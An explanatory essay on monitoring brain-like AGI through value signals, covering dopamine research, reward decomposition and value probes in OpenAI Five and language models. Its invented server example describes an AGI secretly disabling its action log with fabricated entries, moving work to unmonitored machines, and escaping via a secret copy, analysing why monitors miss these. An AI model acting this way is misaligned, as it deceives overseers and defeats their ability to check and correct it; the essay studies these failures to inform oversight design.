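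Triggers can also change within one person. The psychiatrist David Burns describes losing his fear of heights at school, when a teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. After about 15 minutes of terror, it suddenly did. Byrnes suggests that innate circuits eventually overrode the fear response because nothing was happening, and that the resulting error retrained the assessors. He believes this but calls it "speculation piled on top of speculation". If he is right, a strong output from those assessors still meant fear afterwards, but heights no longer produced one.

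The same number can have different effects even when a signal's role is fixed. In the experiment with salty water, the prediction of a salty taste repelled rats with enough salt and attracted rats that were short of it. Chen and Macosko note that puberty, body fat and social dominance can also change the relative strength of innate drives. The rule that combines these inputs stays fixed. The designers of an AGI would know the rule because they wrote it, but an overseer would also need the other inputs to work out what a given reading would do.

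Even a fixed target is only a signal, which may not match what the designers cared about. An assessor for sweetness learns to predict the taste system's response, so it will count an artificial sweetener as sweet. A similar mismatch occurs in nature. According to Chen and Macosko, caribou time their migration by day length, while the growth of the plants they eat depends on temperature. Climate change has shifted when the plants grow, but the caribou still migrate by day length, so the same signal is now a worse guide to food.

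The target also depends on the overrides. When the Steering Subsystem accepts an assessor's output, it sends the same number back as the teaching signal. If the assessor outputs 5, the target is also 5, so the error is zero whether or not 5 was sensible. This training works well for short plans. In the sweater example, the idea of the sweater stays in the person's mind throughout the 30-second walk upstairs, so the pleasure of putting it on can train the assessor on that idea in one step. A plan to take over a company might run for two years before any override showed whether it was good. Until then, the assessor would depend largely on its own earlier outputs. The meaning of its output would therefore be least secure for long plans, which an overseer would probably most want to monitor.

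Some quantities can't have an assessor, because training one requires the Steering Subsystem to determine the right answer, at least in hindsight. This is easy for an electric shock, which a sensor can detect. One reader of Byrnes's posts asked how anyone would do this for deception, which no simple sensor can detect. Designers could train the assessor on examples of deception labelled by people, but it would then predict the labels, including the labellers' mistakes.

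### What dopamine neurons signal

In Byrnes's account, dopamine neurons carry either the teaching signals for most thought assessors or a closely related error signal. Neuroscientists have studied these neurons for decades, so they are a good test of how confidently anyone can say what a brain signal means.

The standard answer comes from *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997), which drew on recordings from monkeys given drops of fruit juice. At first, dopamine neurons fired when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned that a cue predicted the juice, the neurons fired at the cue instead. If the juice failed to arrive, their firing dipped at the time it was due. This is the pattern of a reward prediction error. In a later review, *Updating dopamine reward signals* (2013), Schultz wrote that punishment and attention-grabbing events activate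 these neurons only to a limited extent in properly controlled experiments. He also described the signal as uniform in its timing but varied in many other respects.

That variety has since become much more important. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara et al., 2025) compared two parts of the striatum, a large structure deep in the brain that receives much of its dopamine. Mice heard a burst of tones and were rewarded for going to one side if most were low and to the other if most were high. A fluorescent sensor measured dopamine in the ventral striatum of 7 mice and in the tail of the striatum of 10.

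| Test | Dopamine in the ventral striatum | Dopamine in the tail of the striatum |
|---|---|---|
| A reward arrives | Large response | Very little response |
| The mouse learns the task | Response to the cue grows | Response to movement shrinks |
| White noise replaces a familiar sound | Response to the cue shrinks | Response to movement grows |
| The reward is larger or smaller than expected | Response changes to match | No significant change |

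The signal in the ventral striatum behaved as the standard theory predicts, but the signal in the tail of the striatum fitted an action prediction error. This is the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly its brain predicted that action, and its calculation doesn't include reward. A familiar movement in response to a familiar sound produces a small error, and the same movement after an unfamiliar sound produces a large one.

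This signal also drives learning. When the researchers used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail on one side of the brain as mice chose the opposite side, the mice gradually became more biased towards that choice. The stimulation didn't change the choice the mouse was already making, and mice neither sought nor avoided it. Greenstreet and colleagues conclude that the tail learns to repeat whatever the animal has usually done after a given sound. In their simulations, a learner with only this signal never mastered the task, because it kept repeating its random choices. A learner with both signals did better than one with only the reward-prediction error.

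In real mice, switching off neurons in the tail of the striatum made no significant difference early in training. The effect became consistent only after the mice were choosing correctly more than 65% of the time. The proposed explanation is that a reward-driven system learns the task first, and a habit-driven system then takes over. If a brain-like AGI worked this way, its value function might still produce sensible numbers during a practised task, but they would no longer control its behaviour. An overseer would need to monitor the habit system separately.

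The signal from the tail was harder to read than the table suggests. The researchers left out eight mice because their recordings showed responses to reward, which other laboratories had not found in the tail. They confirmed that the fibres had missed the tail in six of the eight. Leaving out animals because of their results can make a pattern look cleaner than it is, although this check makes that less worrying. The tail responded to threats in the same mice, possibly because it receives dopamine from two groups of neurons. A sensor that adds the two groups' signals together would not measure either one properly.

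Other experiments have found dopamine responses to events with no reward attached. Kutlu and colleagues (2022) found that new but neutral stimuli caused dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, and that the response declined as mice got used to them. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) trained rats to learn first that one neutral cue predicted another, and only later about rewards. Dopamine release followed prediction errors in both stages. A burst of dopamine could therefore mean "better than expected" or only "different from expected". An overseer would learn something about what the system wants from the first kind of burst, but might not from the second.

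Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, reject the reward-prediction account of dopamine. They argue that animals learn by looking back from a reward to what came before it, and that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. Suppose a bell rings 100 times, and 10 rewards arrive, each just after a ring. The bell predicts a reward only 10% of the time, but it preceded every reward, which makes it a good candidate for their cause.

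The two theories often predict the same response, so Jeong and colleagues measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of mice in cases where the predictions differ. In one test, mice received drops of sugar water at random times. If dopamine signaled prediction error, the response should have stayed the same, or shrunk as the mice came to expect sugar in that setting. It grew, as the team's theory predicted.

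A later study, *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found that the amount mice learned from each reward was proportional to the time between rewards. Mice that received a tenth as many rewards in an hour would learn ten times as much from each one, and so the same amount overall. The study's retrospective model explains this result, whereas standard models predict that more cue-reward pairings in the same time should produce more learning.

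Researchers still dispute whether animals predict forwards. Qian and colleagues trained animals to associate a cue with a reward and then added extra rewards. The extra rewards weakened the association more when they came without warning than when a second cue preceded them, which the team took as evidence that animals predict forwards. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that the animals may have treated the two cues as similar. If so, every reward in the two-cue version still followed a cue, which would have protected the original association.

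In a 2024 review, *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, Samuel Gershman and colleagues argue that a broader notion of prediction error can explain why dopamine rises gradually as an animal approaches a reward, why it responds to sights and movements, and how it influences choices. They also accept that some findings seem to need a different kind of explanation. This middle position is probably the fairest reading of the evidence. The original theory describes some dopamine signals well, but we can't tell what a neuron's activity means just from knowing that it releases dopamine.

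Even "reward prediction error" can be too vague. In *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, the model that best matched dopamine in one part of the striatum compared the reward with a prediction based only on the visible or audible stimulus. If the stimulus alone predicts a reward of 3, but everything the animal knows predicts 5, then a reward of 5 produces an error of +2 in this model and zero in the standard one.

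### Labelling a wire instead of decoding it

The designers of an AGI arguably wouldn't have to decode its signals. Neuroscientists look for a formula that fits their recordings, and often several do, but engineers would start with the formula. If a line of code calculates a reward prediction error and stores the result, they can tell from the code what the variable holds and which inputs the calculation uses, without running an experiment. They could also record each signal separately and replay the same moment with one input changed.

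This reply answers most of the objections drawn from the dopamine evidence. Jeong and Gershman disagree about which quantity the brain calculates, but the designers of an AGI would have chosen the quantity when they wrote the code. The reply would fail if the designers copied the brain's circuits without understanding them, or let an automated search design the Steering Subsystem, because they might then have a working signal that nobody could define.

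Even a correct label identifies only a signal's role and training target. The situations that will trigger the signal can't be listed in advance, because the assessor learns them from experience and may generalise wrongly. Unlabelled signals may also matter. Someone who monitored only reward prediction errors in Greenstreet's mice would have missed the habit system, and researchers have found neurons in language models that behave like reward signals even though the designers never put them there.

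### LeCun's cost module

Byrnes's design is not the only one with signals of this kind. Yann LeCun's proposal, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), includes a cost module that measures how uncomfortable the system's situation is. Low numbers are good, so the sign is the opposite of valence. The total cost has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

Here, s is the system's representation of a present or imagined state of the world. IC is the intrinsic cost, which designers hard-wire and training cannot change. TC is the trainable critic, which predicts future intrinsic cost. It learns by recalling a past state from memory, looking up the intrinsic cost that followed, and adjusting its prediction to match. The intrinsic cost therefore plays much the same role as reward, and the critic much the same role as the valence guess.

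LeCun's system imagines a sequence of actions, predicts the states that would follow, and adjusts the actions to reduce the total predicted cost, whereas the other design keeps or drops one thought at a time. An overseer could read the predicted cost of each imagined step before LeCun's system acted, which might show where in the plan the system expected to benefit.

The first step of Byrnes's argument also applies to LeCun's design. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired, but its input is a learned representation. LeCun suggests that designers might make the system feel good when it perceives joy in nearby humans. A fixed formula can't detect joy in a representation whose format isn't known until after training. Designers would have to either train a separate detector on examples of joy, which would in effect be a thought assessor, or keep part of the representation in a fixed format.

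A third component, the configurator, makes the total cost harder to interpret. The intrinsic cost is a weighted sum of several terms, and the configurator can change the weights to suit the current task. Suppose a low battery contributes 2 and a distressed person contributes 6, both with a weight of 1, so the intrinsic cost is 8. If the configurator reduces the weight on distress to 0.1, the cost falls to 2 + 0.6 = 2.6, although the person is just as distressed as before. An overseer who saw only the total might think the situation had improved, so the monitor would have to record each term and its weight.

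## What accurate readings would tell an overseer

The value of a thought in Byrnes's design is a total, and a total can hide changes in its parts, as the total cost in LeCun's design does when the configurator alters a weight. Suppose engineers measured the value perfectly, every reading arrived before the AGI acted, and every output correctly predicted its own training signal. An output trained on human approval, for example, would correctly predict how much approval the AGI would receive. An overseer would still have to work out what the AGI was planning and why.

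### The same value for sabotage and honest work

The main objection, which Byrnes raised himself, is that a thought's value doesn't show whether the thought is dangerous. In his 2021 post *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, he imagines that an overseer has somehow discovered that an AGI is thinking about its own thinking. The AGI might be planning to sabotage the overseer's monitoring tools, or it might be improving its reasoning in a way the overseer would welcome. The thought has a high value in both cases, because otherwise the AGI would be thinking about something else. Byrnes concludes that the value is "entirely useless for interpretability", the effort to understand what goes on inside an AI system.

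An overseer learns little from a valence reading because the AGI uses valence to compare very different options. To choose between repairing a server and answering an email, for example, it has to rate both on a single scale, and the rating leaves out everything about them except how good they look to the AGI.

The value doesn't reveal a motive, but it still helps an overseer who already knows what the thought is about, so "entirely useless" is a little too strong.

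Much simpler agents have the same problem. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an agent had to reach a green square, and one of the study's baseline explanations gave the agent's average value as 9.84 for going up and 9.66 for going down. These numbers show that the agent slightly preferred to go up, but they don't show why. The lower route might have been longer or riskier.

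Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, prove that this is a limit of values in general. Their example is an agent that can go up or down. Each direction leads to a different place, where the best move earns 2 points. The value at the start is 2 whichever way the agent intends to go, so it doesn't reveal the agent's route. The same ambiguity can arise whenever a task has more than one best strategy. Yau and colleagues conclude that designers have to collect the missing information while the agent learns. A brain-like AGI would already hold some of it in its world-model, but in a form that overseers couldn't easily decode.

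### One value for each kind of reward

Byrnes's remedy relies on the fact that reward usually has several sources. A person's brain issues rewards for eating when hungry and for learning that someone they respect likes them. An AGI's designers might reward it for following yesterday's command and, separately, for following last week's. Normally a program would add these rewards together before the learning system received them. Byrnes proposes passing them on separately and training one value output for each. If the total reward is

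R = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ

then the total value is

V = V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ

where each numbered V predicts future reward of one kind. The parts add up to the total because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. This requires all the outputs to use the same discount factor and to predict the results of the same behaviour. The AGI still compares thoughts by their total value, so its choices don't change, but an overseer can now see the parts.

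Separate outputs also reveal changes that cancel out in the total. Suppose the AGI switches from a plan valued at 2 for task success and 6 for human approval to one valued at 8 and 0. The total stays at 8, so the overall prediction error is zero, but the separate errors are +6 for task success and −6 for approval. An overseer who saw them would know that the AGI had stopped expecting people to approve of what it was doing.

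Byrnes estimates that the extra outputs would add only a few percent to the computation needed to run the system. In a typical neural network, only a tiny fraction of the connections lead to the final outputs, so 20 value outputs need little more computation than one. He first presented the idea as brainstorming but became more confident within months, after readers told him that machine-learning researchers were already building similar systems and he came to believe that the brain does more or less the same thing.

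Researchers call the method reward decomposition. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) gives the example of a strategy game in which damage to enemies brings positive reward and damage to allies brings negative reward. For each possible action, a display shows a "reward bar" for each kind of reward. An attack might have a tall positive bar for enemy damage and a short negative one for ally damage.

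People do learn something from such displays. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) tested how well participants could judge which kinds of reward an agent preferred, in a Pac-Man game and in a highway simulation. Reward decomposition improved their answers in both. Also showing them selected moments of the agent's behaviour didn't help further overall, but it did in the highway simulation when the agent valued two kinds of reward almost equally. The test favoured decomposition, because the bars showed almost exactly what participants had to judge. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) accepts that reward-based explanations may help laypeople see how an agent's objectives affect its decisions, but finds that people need further explanation before they can act on them.

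The AGI also learns which thoughts to bring to mind. Byrnes would still train the part that does this on the total reward alone, because training it separately for each kind of reward could take several times as much computation. The separate values would therefore help explain why the AGI kept a thought, but not why the thought occurred to it.

### Tracing a value to its source

Byrnes claims that an overseer could see which kind of reward had made a thought appealing, "no matter how indirect the path" between the two. People can't see this in themselves. Someone who puts a candy wrapper in the bin may not know whether the habit comes from a lifetime of social approval or from a liking for tidy places.

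The claim follows from how the outputs learn. In one of Byrnes's examples, an AGI has a trick for organizing its thoughts. The trick helps it brainstorm, brainstorming helps it prove theorems, and the theorems help it debug code. Suppose debugged code earns a reward of 8 for task success and nothing for approval. The thought of debugging then acquires the values (8, 0). The thought of proving a useful theorem takes its values from the debugging that follows it, and so on back to the trick. Each update adjusts the task-success value using only task-success numbers, and the approval value using only approval numbers, so the trick also ends up with (8, 0), however many steps separate it from the reward.

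Discounting makes both values smaller but doesn't change their proportions if the two rewards arrive together. With γ = 0.9, values of (6, 2) become about (3.9, 1.3) four steps earlier, and task success still accounts for three-quarters of the total.

A thought's appeal can also come from more than one source. Suppose the AGI's trick leads half the time to debugged code, worth (8, 0), and half the time to a flattering report, worth (0, 8). The trick's values will be (4, 4). An overseer who didn't understand the trick could still tell from these values that half of its appeal came from approval. This is the best feature of Byrnes's proposal, because a very capable AGI would probably have many thoughts that no person could follow.

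However, the overseer wouldn't see the steps in between. From (4, 4), nobody could work out that the trick involved brainstorming, theorems or flattery.

The values also don't distinguish what an AGI wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. Byrnes thinks the brain mixes the two. When he first owned a smartphone, he took it out of his pocket to check Twitter. After a while, reaching for the phone became appealing in itself, and he would do it without knowing why. An AGI might come to find getting access to more servers appealing in the same way, because it had so often helped with tasks. The value of getting access would then appear under task success, just like the value of finishing a task.

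That label could falsely reassure an overseer. *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, which Byrnes published in 2025, argues that a secret copy of an AI outside the laboratory would help the AI with almost anything its reward might measure. If the AI wanted to write a great scientific paper, the copy could run its own experiments and hire human ghostwriters. An escape plan could therefore have a high value for task success and little value of any other kind. The overseer would correctly learn that the AGI wanted to do its job well, but might not suspect that it planned to escape to do so.

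Byrnes has suggested that an AGI might also record how each concept became appealing, for example that an innate drive made Twitter appealing and Twitter then made the phone appealing. This would restore some of the missing steps, though he doesn't know whether it could work.

### Three thoughts with the same total

An invented example shows how far two components can take an overseer. An AGI maintains a company's servers and keeps a log of its actions, which its overseers read. It has one value output for task success and one for human approval. At different times, it considers tidying the log, disabling it openly and disabling it secretly:

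| Thought | Task success | Human approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the log | 4 | +1 | 5 |
| Disable the log, expecting discovery | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Disable the log, expecting no discovery | 4 | +1 | 5 |

Disabling the log openly gives the AGI more time for its main task, but the AGI expects the overseers to object. Disabling it secretly takes extra work because the AGI has to invent believable entries, which reduces the value for task success to 4. The overseers will approve of what looks to them like a neat log.

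The total is the same for all three thoughts. The separate values distinguish disabling the log openly from the other two, because they show that the AGI is attracted to something it expects people to dislike. But the values are identical for tidying the log and for disabling it secretly, so no way of combining them could distinguish those two thoughts. Doubling the weight on approval, for example, would give both a total of 6. Byrnes also considers a rule under which the AGI acts only if every component favours the action. That rule would stop the AGI from disabling the log openly but not from doing it secretly.

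The approval output is working correctly throughout, because it learned to predict the approval the AGI receives, and the AGI is about to receive some. But the overseer wants to know how much approval the AGI deserves, meaning how people would react if they knew everything it had done. Nobody can use that reaction as a training signal, because nobody knows everything the AGI has done. Byrnes makes the same point about reward when he writes that a penalty for lying "looks the same as" a penalty for getting caught lying.

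In practice, the AGI would often be unsure whether the overseers would find out. Let p be the probability of discovery. If discovery brings −1 and secrecy brings +1, then

approval value = (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

With a 20% chance of discovery, the reading is +0.6. It becomes negative only when the chance is above 50%, so an alarm that went off below zero would mainly catch plans the overseers would probably have discovered anyway. It would still be useful because it would catch them before the AGI had disabled the log. Raising the threshold to +0.8 would catch any attempt with more than a 10% chance of discovery, but the alarm would also go off for every harmless chore that earned only mild approval.

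Stricter checks during training would make the readings more informative. Suppose the overseers investigated before giving approval and found 90% of disabled logs. Disabling a log would then earn 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 on average. If the AGI couldn't tell which attempts would succeed, its approval value would stay near −0.8 for all of them, and the alarm would work.

Byrnes expects a capable AGI to learn which kinds of tampering people notice. He compares it to a prisoner who has tried to escape several times and been harshly punished each time. If a riot later leaves the guards dead and the front door open, the prisoner will leave, because the punishments only taught him which attempts would fail and he never stopped wanting to get out. An accurate approval output would also learn which tampering people notice, so it would give a positive reading in exactly the cases where the overseers were about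 to miss something.

Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what an AI visibly does or on the state of the world. A reward that also depended on the AGI's thoughts could penalize the intention to deceive, and an output trained on that reward would distinguish tidying the log from secretly disabling it. He thinks human social instincts include rewards that depend on thoughts. But the Steering Subsystem would need some way to recognize deceptive thoughts before it could issue such a reward, and the overseer could then use that method directly.

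### Ersatz interpretability

Byrnes later called this kind of monitoring "ersatz interpretability", meaning an inferior imitation of the real thing. Real interpretability, as he defines it, would let someone look at any part of a trained system and understand what it does, how and why. With the ersatz kind, overseers can only get answers to questions that the designers chose in advance, such as whether a thought involves eating or something the system has learned to associate with eating. He considers this better than nothing and offers it as one possible part of a safety plan that he hasn't worked out.

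Designers can also add outputs that predict things other than reward, have no influence on the AGI's choices, and exist only for monitoring. In the server log example, they could train an output to predict whether the log will stop recording the AGI's real actions, using a second, hidden recorder to provide the right answer. With that probability as a third number, the overseer could tell tidying the log from secretly disabling it, because the readings might be (4, +1, 0%) for the first and (4, +1, 95%) for the second.

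This works because the designers thought of the danger and could detect it during training. The AGI might instead leave the log alone and move some of its work to a machine that neither recorder covers. An output trained only to detect disabled or falsified logs on the original servers could correctly predict that those logs would stay intact while the AGI acted unseen. The designers could add an output for unfamiliar machines, but they could still cover only the dangers they had thought of.

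Yau and colleagues offer a more systematic way to choose the questions. While their agent learns its values, it also learns a belief map, which records how often it expects to take each possible action in each possible situation. Multiplying each of these frequencies by the reward for that action in that situation, and adding up the results, gives the agent's value exactly. In the example with two routes worth 2 points each, the belief map shows which route the agent expects to take.

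A belief map can also show that an agent acted for a mistaken reason. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent well and another on a small, fixed set of past games. The second, poorly trained agent stopped taking cards too early. Its map showed that it overestimated its chance of going bust, which means losing by exceeding 21.

The guarantee that the map matches the values applies to agents that store their estimates in a table, not to neural networks, though the method also performed well with those. A bigger problem is that nobody could list every situation an AGI might bring about, whereas the situations in blackjack make a short list that people wrote and understand. The AGI's designers would have to choose a limited number of events to track, which again means choosing the questions in advance.

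Byrnes has argued for training at least one detector for every word in the dictionary. Even 20 accurate yes-or-no detectors could produce 2²⁰, or about a million, different patterns, so a full dictionary could narrow down the subject of a thought considerably. But a list of the words involved in a thought leaves out how they relate to each other. The detectors for "human", "AI" and "deceive" might all respond when the AGI planned to deceive a human, when it suspected that a human was deceiving it, and when it remembered a film about a dishonest robot. Byrnes considers it especially hard to distinguish "I am deceiving Bob" from "Alice is deceiving Bob", although an overseer would urgently need to know which one the AGI was thinking.

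### How the readings compare with written reasoning

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) proposes the goal of thought logging, which would mean keeping a record of an AI system's propositional attitudes as they change. These are attitudes such as belief, desire or a degree of confidence, each directed at a proposition such as "it is hot outside". People usually explain each other's behaviour through them. A component value would be only half of an entry in such a record, because it resembles the strength of a desire, labelled with the kind of reward involved, but leaves out the proposition that the desire is about. A detector for a single word supplies part of a proposition but no attitude.

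Written reasoning can supply both halves. The sentence "I'll disable the log, because nobody checks it on Sundays" contains an intention, a belief and a reason. To compare the two sources fairly, the table below assumes that the written reasoning is also accurate, though real chains of thought often leave things out. The table's first three questions resemble those in *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024), which presents a method for explaining what an agent intends to do, how and why.

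| Question | Component values | Accurate written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| What is the AGI planning? | Only whether the plan fits a preset category | Yes |
| By what steps? | No | Yes, as far as it writes them down |
| For which motive? | Yes, by kind of reward | Often, if the AGI knows its own motive |
| What reaction does it expect from people? | Yes, if approval has its own output | Only if it mentions one |
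| How confident is it? | Only if the outputs predict a range | Sometimes, in words |
| Does the plan contain a danger nobody foresaw? | No, though an odd pattern may be a clue | Yes, if a reader recognizes the danger |

The component values are most useful for identifying motives. Like the person with the candy wrapper, an AGI might not know why a habit appealed to it, and any explanation it wrote would then be a guess. The values would still show where the appeal came from. They would also cover every thought the AGI considered, including those it never put into words, and the overseer wouldn't have to rely on the AGI to mention what it expected people to think.

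A value is an average, so it doesn't show how confident the AGI is. Designers could instead train an output to predict the probability of each result. If the AGI expected indifference, the overseer would see 100% at 0. If the AGI thought praise (+1) and anger (−1) were equally likely, the overseer would see 50% at each. The overseer could then distinguish a gamble on not getting caught from a dull chore, even if both had the same average.

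The most important difference is in the last row. Written language can describe nearly anything, so someone who reads "nobody checks it on Sundays" can recognize the danger even if they had never considered that the AGI might know the auditors' schedule. A set of outputs has a fixed vocabulary, so a new kind of danger will show up only as an unusual combination of familiar readings, if it shows up at all.

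### Choosing which thoughts to inspect

The readings might still help an overseer decide where to look in the world-model. Byrnes imagines an investigator searching it for the concept of deception. The investigator shows the AGI the word "deception", and a few thousand entries become active. They then play it a video of one person deceiving another and look for entries that are active both times. Those entries might or might not be the AGI's concept of deception. This search would be far too slow to do for every thought, so overseers would have to choose a few to examine.

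Component values could make that selection much better than chance. A positive total with a negative value for approval would be an obvious reason to look closer, as might happen when the AGI considers openly disabling the log. A source of reward that didn't fit the job would be another reason. If the AGI's task was to debug code, and most of the value of its current thought came from approval, it might be working on how the code would look to a reviewer. An abrupt shift from one component to another could reveal a change of plan, even if the total stayed the same.

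Researchers have used values in a similar way with simple agents. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) used each agent's own value estimates to pick moments "important" enough to show participants, so people studying different agents saw different moments.

Some invented numbers show how much this could help. Suppose an AGI has 100,000 thoughts a day, 10 of which belong to a dangerous plan, and its overseers can inspect 200. If they choose at random, they will find an average of 10 × 200 ÷ 100,000 = 0.02 dangerous thoughts a day, or one every 50 days. Suppose instead that a rule based on the component values selects 1,000 thoughts, including 6 of the dangerous ones. If the overseers inspect 200 of those at random, they will find an average of 6 × 200 ÷ 1,000 = 1.2 a day, which is 60 times as many. Both figures assume that the overseers would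 recognize a dangerous thought when they inspected it.

The other four dangerous thoughts are like the thought of secretly disabling the log. Their readings look ordinary, so the rule never selects them. The overseers could reserve 50 of their daily inspections for thoughts chosen at random, but these would find one of the four only about once every 500 days. Random checks work much better against a plan that takes a lot of thinking. If the hidden plan took 1,000 thoughts a day, the same 50 inspections would find one of those thoughts about every two days.

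Overseers could also try to make a hidden plan show up in the readings by changing what the AGI expects. Suppose they announce that an outside auditor will compare the log with the servers' own records tomorrow. Once the AGI takes this into account, its approval value should stay the same or rise if it is tidying the log, but fall towards −1 if it is secretly disabling it. If the value fell, the overseers would know which thought to inspect, though not what the AGI had been planning. The AGI would have to believe the announcement, and be thinking about the plan when it heard or return to it later. If it had already finished tampering and never thought about the log again, the value wouldn't change.

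## Experiments that read value signals in existing AI systems

Nobody can try this monitoring on a brain-like AGI yet, but researchers have read comparable signals in a video-game agent and in language models. The game agent's designers gave it prediction outputs, as Byrnes proposes, though its knowledge was limited to the game. Language models can reason about almost anything, but nobody designed their value-like signals, so researchers had to search for them.

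### Prediction outputs in OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five was a set of five neural networks that OpenAI trained to play Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five characters try to invade each other's base. An average game lasts about 40 minutes. Each network controlled one character and had a memory, a list of numbers that it updated at every step. The networks produced no written notes, so any plan lasting more than a moment had to be stored mainly in that memory. In this respect, OpenAI Five resembles a brain-like AGI more closely than a language model does.

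In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained small networks called decoders to predict future events from OpenAI Five's memory. Some decoders predicted a single kind of reward, such as gold or kills, much like the separate value outputs that Byrnes suggested two years later. Others predicted milestones, such as the team destroying a tower or a character reaching a certain place on the map. One predicted the probability of winning. A reader of *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* pointed Byrnes to OpenAI Five, among other earlier systems.

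The decoders learned much as a value function does. OpenAI trained the agent on slices of play 34 seconds long, so a decoder often couldn't see whether the event it predicted ever happened. At the end of each slice, it used its own latest prediction in place of the missing outcome. For a milestone, it learned to match the target

yₜ = max(γyₜ₊₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is 1 if the milestone occurs on the next frame and 0 otherwise, and yₜ₊₁ is the target one frame later. The discount factor γ was 1 − 1/900, and the agent took about 7.5 steps a second. If each frame is one step, the target is about 0.6 a minute before a tower falls, rises to about 0.8 at half a minute, and reaches 1 just before the fall.

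A decoder's output therefore depends on both how soon an event would happen and how likely it is. A reading of 0.6 could mean that the team will certainly destroy the tower in a minute, or that it has a 60% chance of destroying it now. Designers could distinguish the two cases by training a second output that discounts twice as fast. This output would be about 0.37 in the first case but still 0.6 in the second.

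The readings anticipated what the team would do, though some were wrong. In April 2019, OpenAI Five played the world champions, OG. In the first game, the decoders predicted an attack on towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to destroy them. By then the decoders were also predicting an attack on towers inside the enemy base, which came 29 seconds later. In the second game, an enemy character came to defend a tower, and the decoders stopped predicting that the attack would continue. The wrong readings included a predicted death that the character narrowly escaped. Raiman and colleagues conclude that the agent planned 30 to 90 seconds ahead, which is shorter than the "minutes" stated in the paper's abstract.

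It is harder to tell whether the decoders were reading plans. A decoder might predict an attack because the network intended one, or because the memory recorded five healthy characters standing next to a weakly defended tower. The decoders also predicted the enemy's successes, which the agent didn't plan. These predictions kept improving until the end of training, while predictions of the team's own successes peaked less than a fifth of the way through. The study includes no comparison with a decoder given only the game state, which would have shown how much the agent's memory added.

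A forecast would still be enough for some purposes, such as warning overseers that an AGI's log was about to become inaccurate.

Most of the outputs had no effect on how the agent played. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the main paper on the agent, the training signal from nearly all of these predictions stopped at the small networks that made them, so it did not train the agent to make its memory easier or harder to read. The exception was the win prediction, which passed a very weak training signal back into the agent "for historical reasons".

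The designers of a brain-like AGI could attach monitoring outputs in the same way, but an event such as deception would be much harder to label than a falling tower.

### The search for value neurons

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for value and prediction-error signals in models that nobody had built to contain them. Most of their tests used maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With this reward, the value of a half-written answer is the probability that the model will finish it correctly. If 7 out of 10 continuations would end in the right answer, the value is 0.7.

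There is some reason to expect such a signal. In an idealized form of reinforcement learning, a system's choices follow the rule

log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

where π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s, Q(s, a) is the value of taking that action, V(s) is the value of the state, and τ sets how random the choices are. A model that chooses its next words well might therefore contain information about value. Xu and colleagues present this as motivation rather than proof, and it would make a weak proof. If two continuations have Q-values of 0.8 and 0.6, the system prefers the first exactly as strongly as it would if they were 0.3 and 0.1, because only the difference matters. A model could in principle choose well without representing how likely it was to succeed.

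Each layer of a language model passes a long list of numbers to the next. Xu and colleagues call each of these numbers a neuron. Their value probe was a small network that took in all the neurons of one layer and produced a single number. They trained it with temporal-difference learning, using the grade for the finished answer as the only reward. They then tested the probe when the model had read the question but hadn't started its answer.

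To find out which neurons mattered, the researchers added up the sizes of each neuron's connections into the probe and removed the neurons with the smallest totals. The probe's predictions hardly got worse, even when less than 1% of the neurons remained. The researchers found the same pattern in Qwen, Llama and Phi models, and call the remaining neurons value neurons.

This pruning test shows that a few neurons are enough, but it doesn't rule out that the others carry the same information.

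The readings were somewhat better than guessing. The researchers scored them by the chance that a question the model went on to answer correctly would get a higher reading than one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Across four models and two sets of questions, the value neurons averaged 0.67, compared with 0.62 for the length of the question and 0.52 for asking the model to state its confidence. For the smallest model, question length scored higher than the value neurons on both sets. The value neurons' average may also be slightly too high, because it uses the best level of pruning in each case. When the probe read the last word of a finished answer instead, its score was mostly above 0.8, but the earlier, weaker reading matters more to an overseer who wants a warning before a system acts.

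The value neurons seem to exist before any reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues compared a base model with two versions of it trained with reinforcement learning. If each model had 40 value neurons, the base model would share about 18 with either trained version, compared with fewer than one by chance. But more than half would differ, and the researchers accept that a probe may need updating when a model's behaviour changes substantially, a problem that a built-in valence signal would avoid.

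Finding the prediction-error signal took more work, because Xu and colleagues had to measure how much each paragraph of an answer had helped. They stopped the model after each paragraph and had it finish the answer several times from there. If 3 in 10 attempts succeeded when started just before a paragraph and 8 in 10 succeeded when started just after it, the error for that paragraph was about +0.5. They then trained a second probe to predict these errors from the model's internal activity, and again a small share of the neurons was enough. They call these dopamine neurons, but claim only that they play a similar role in the computation, not that they correspond to biological ones.

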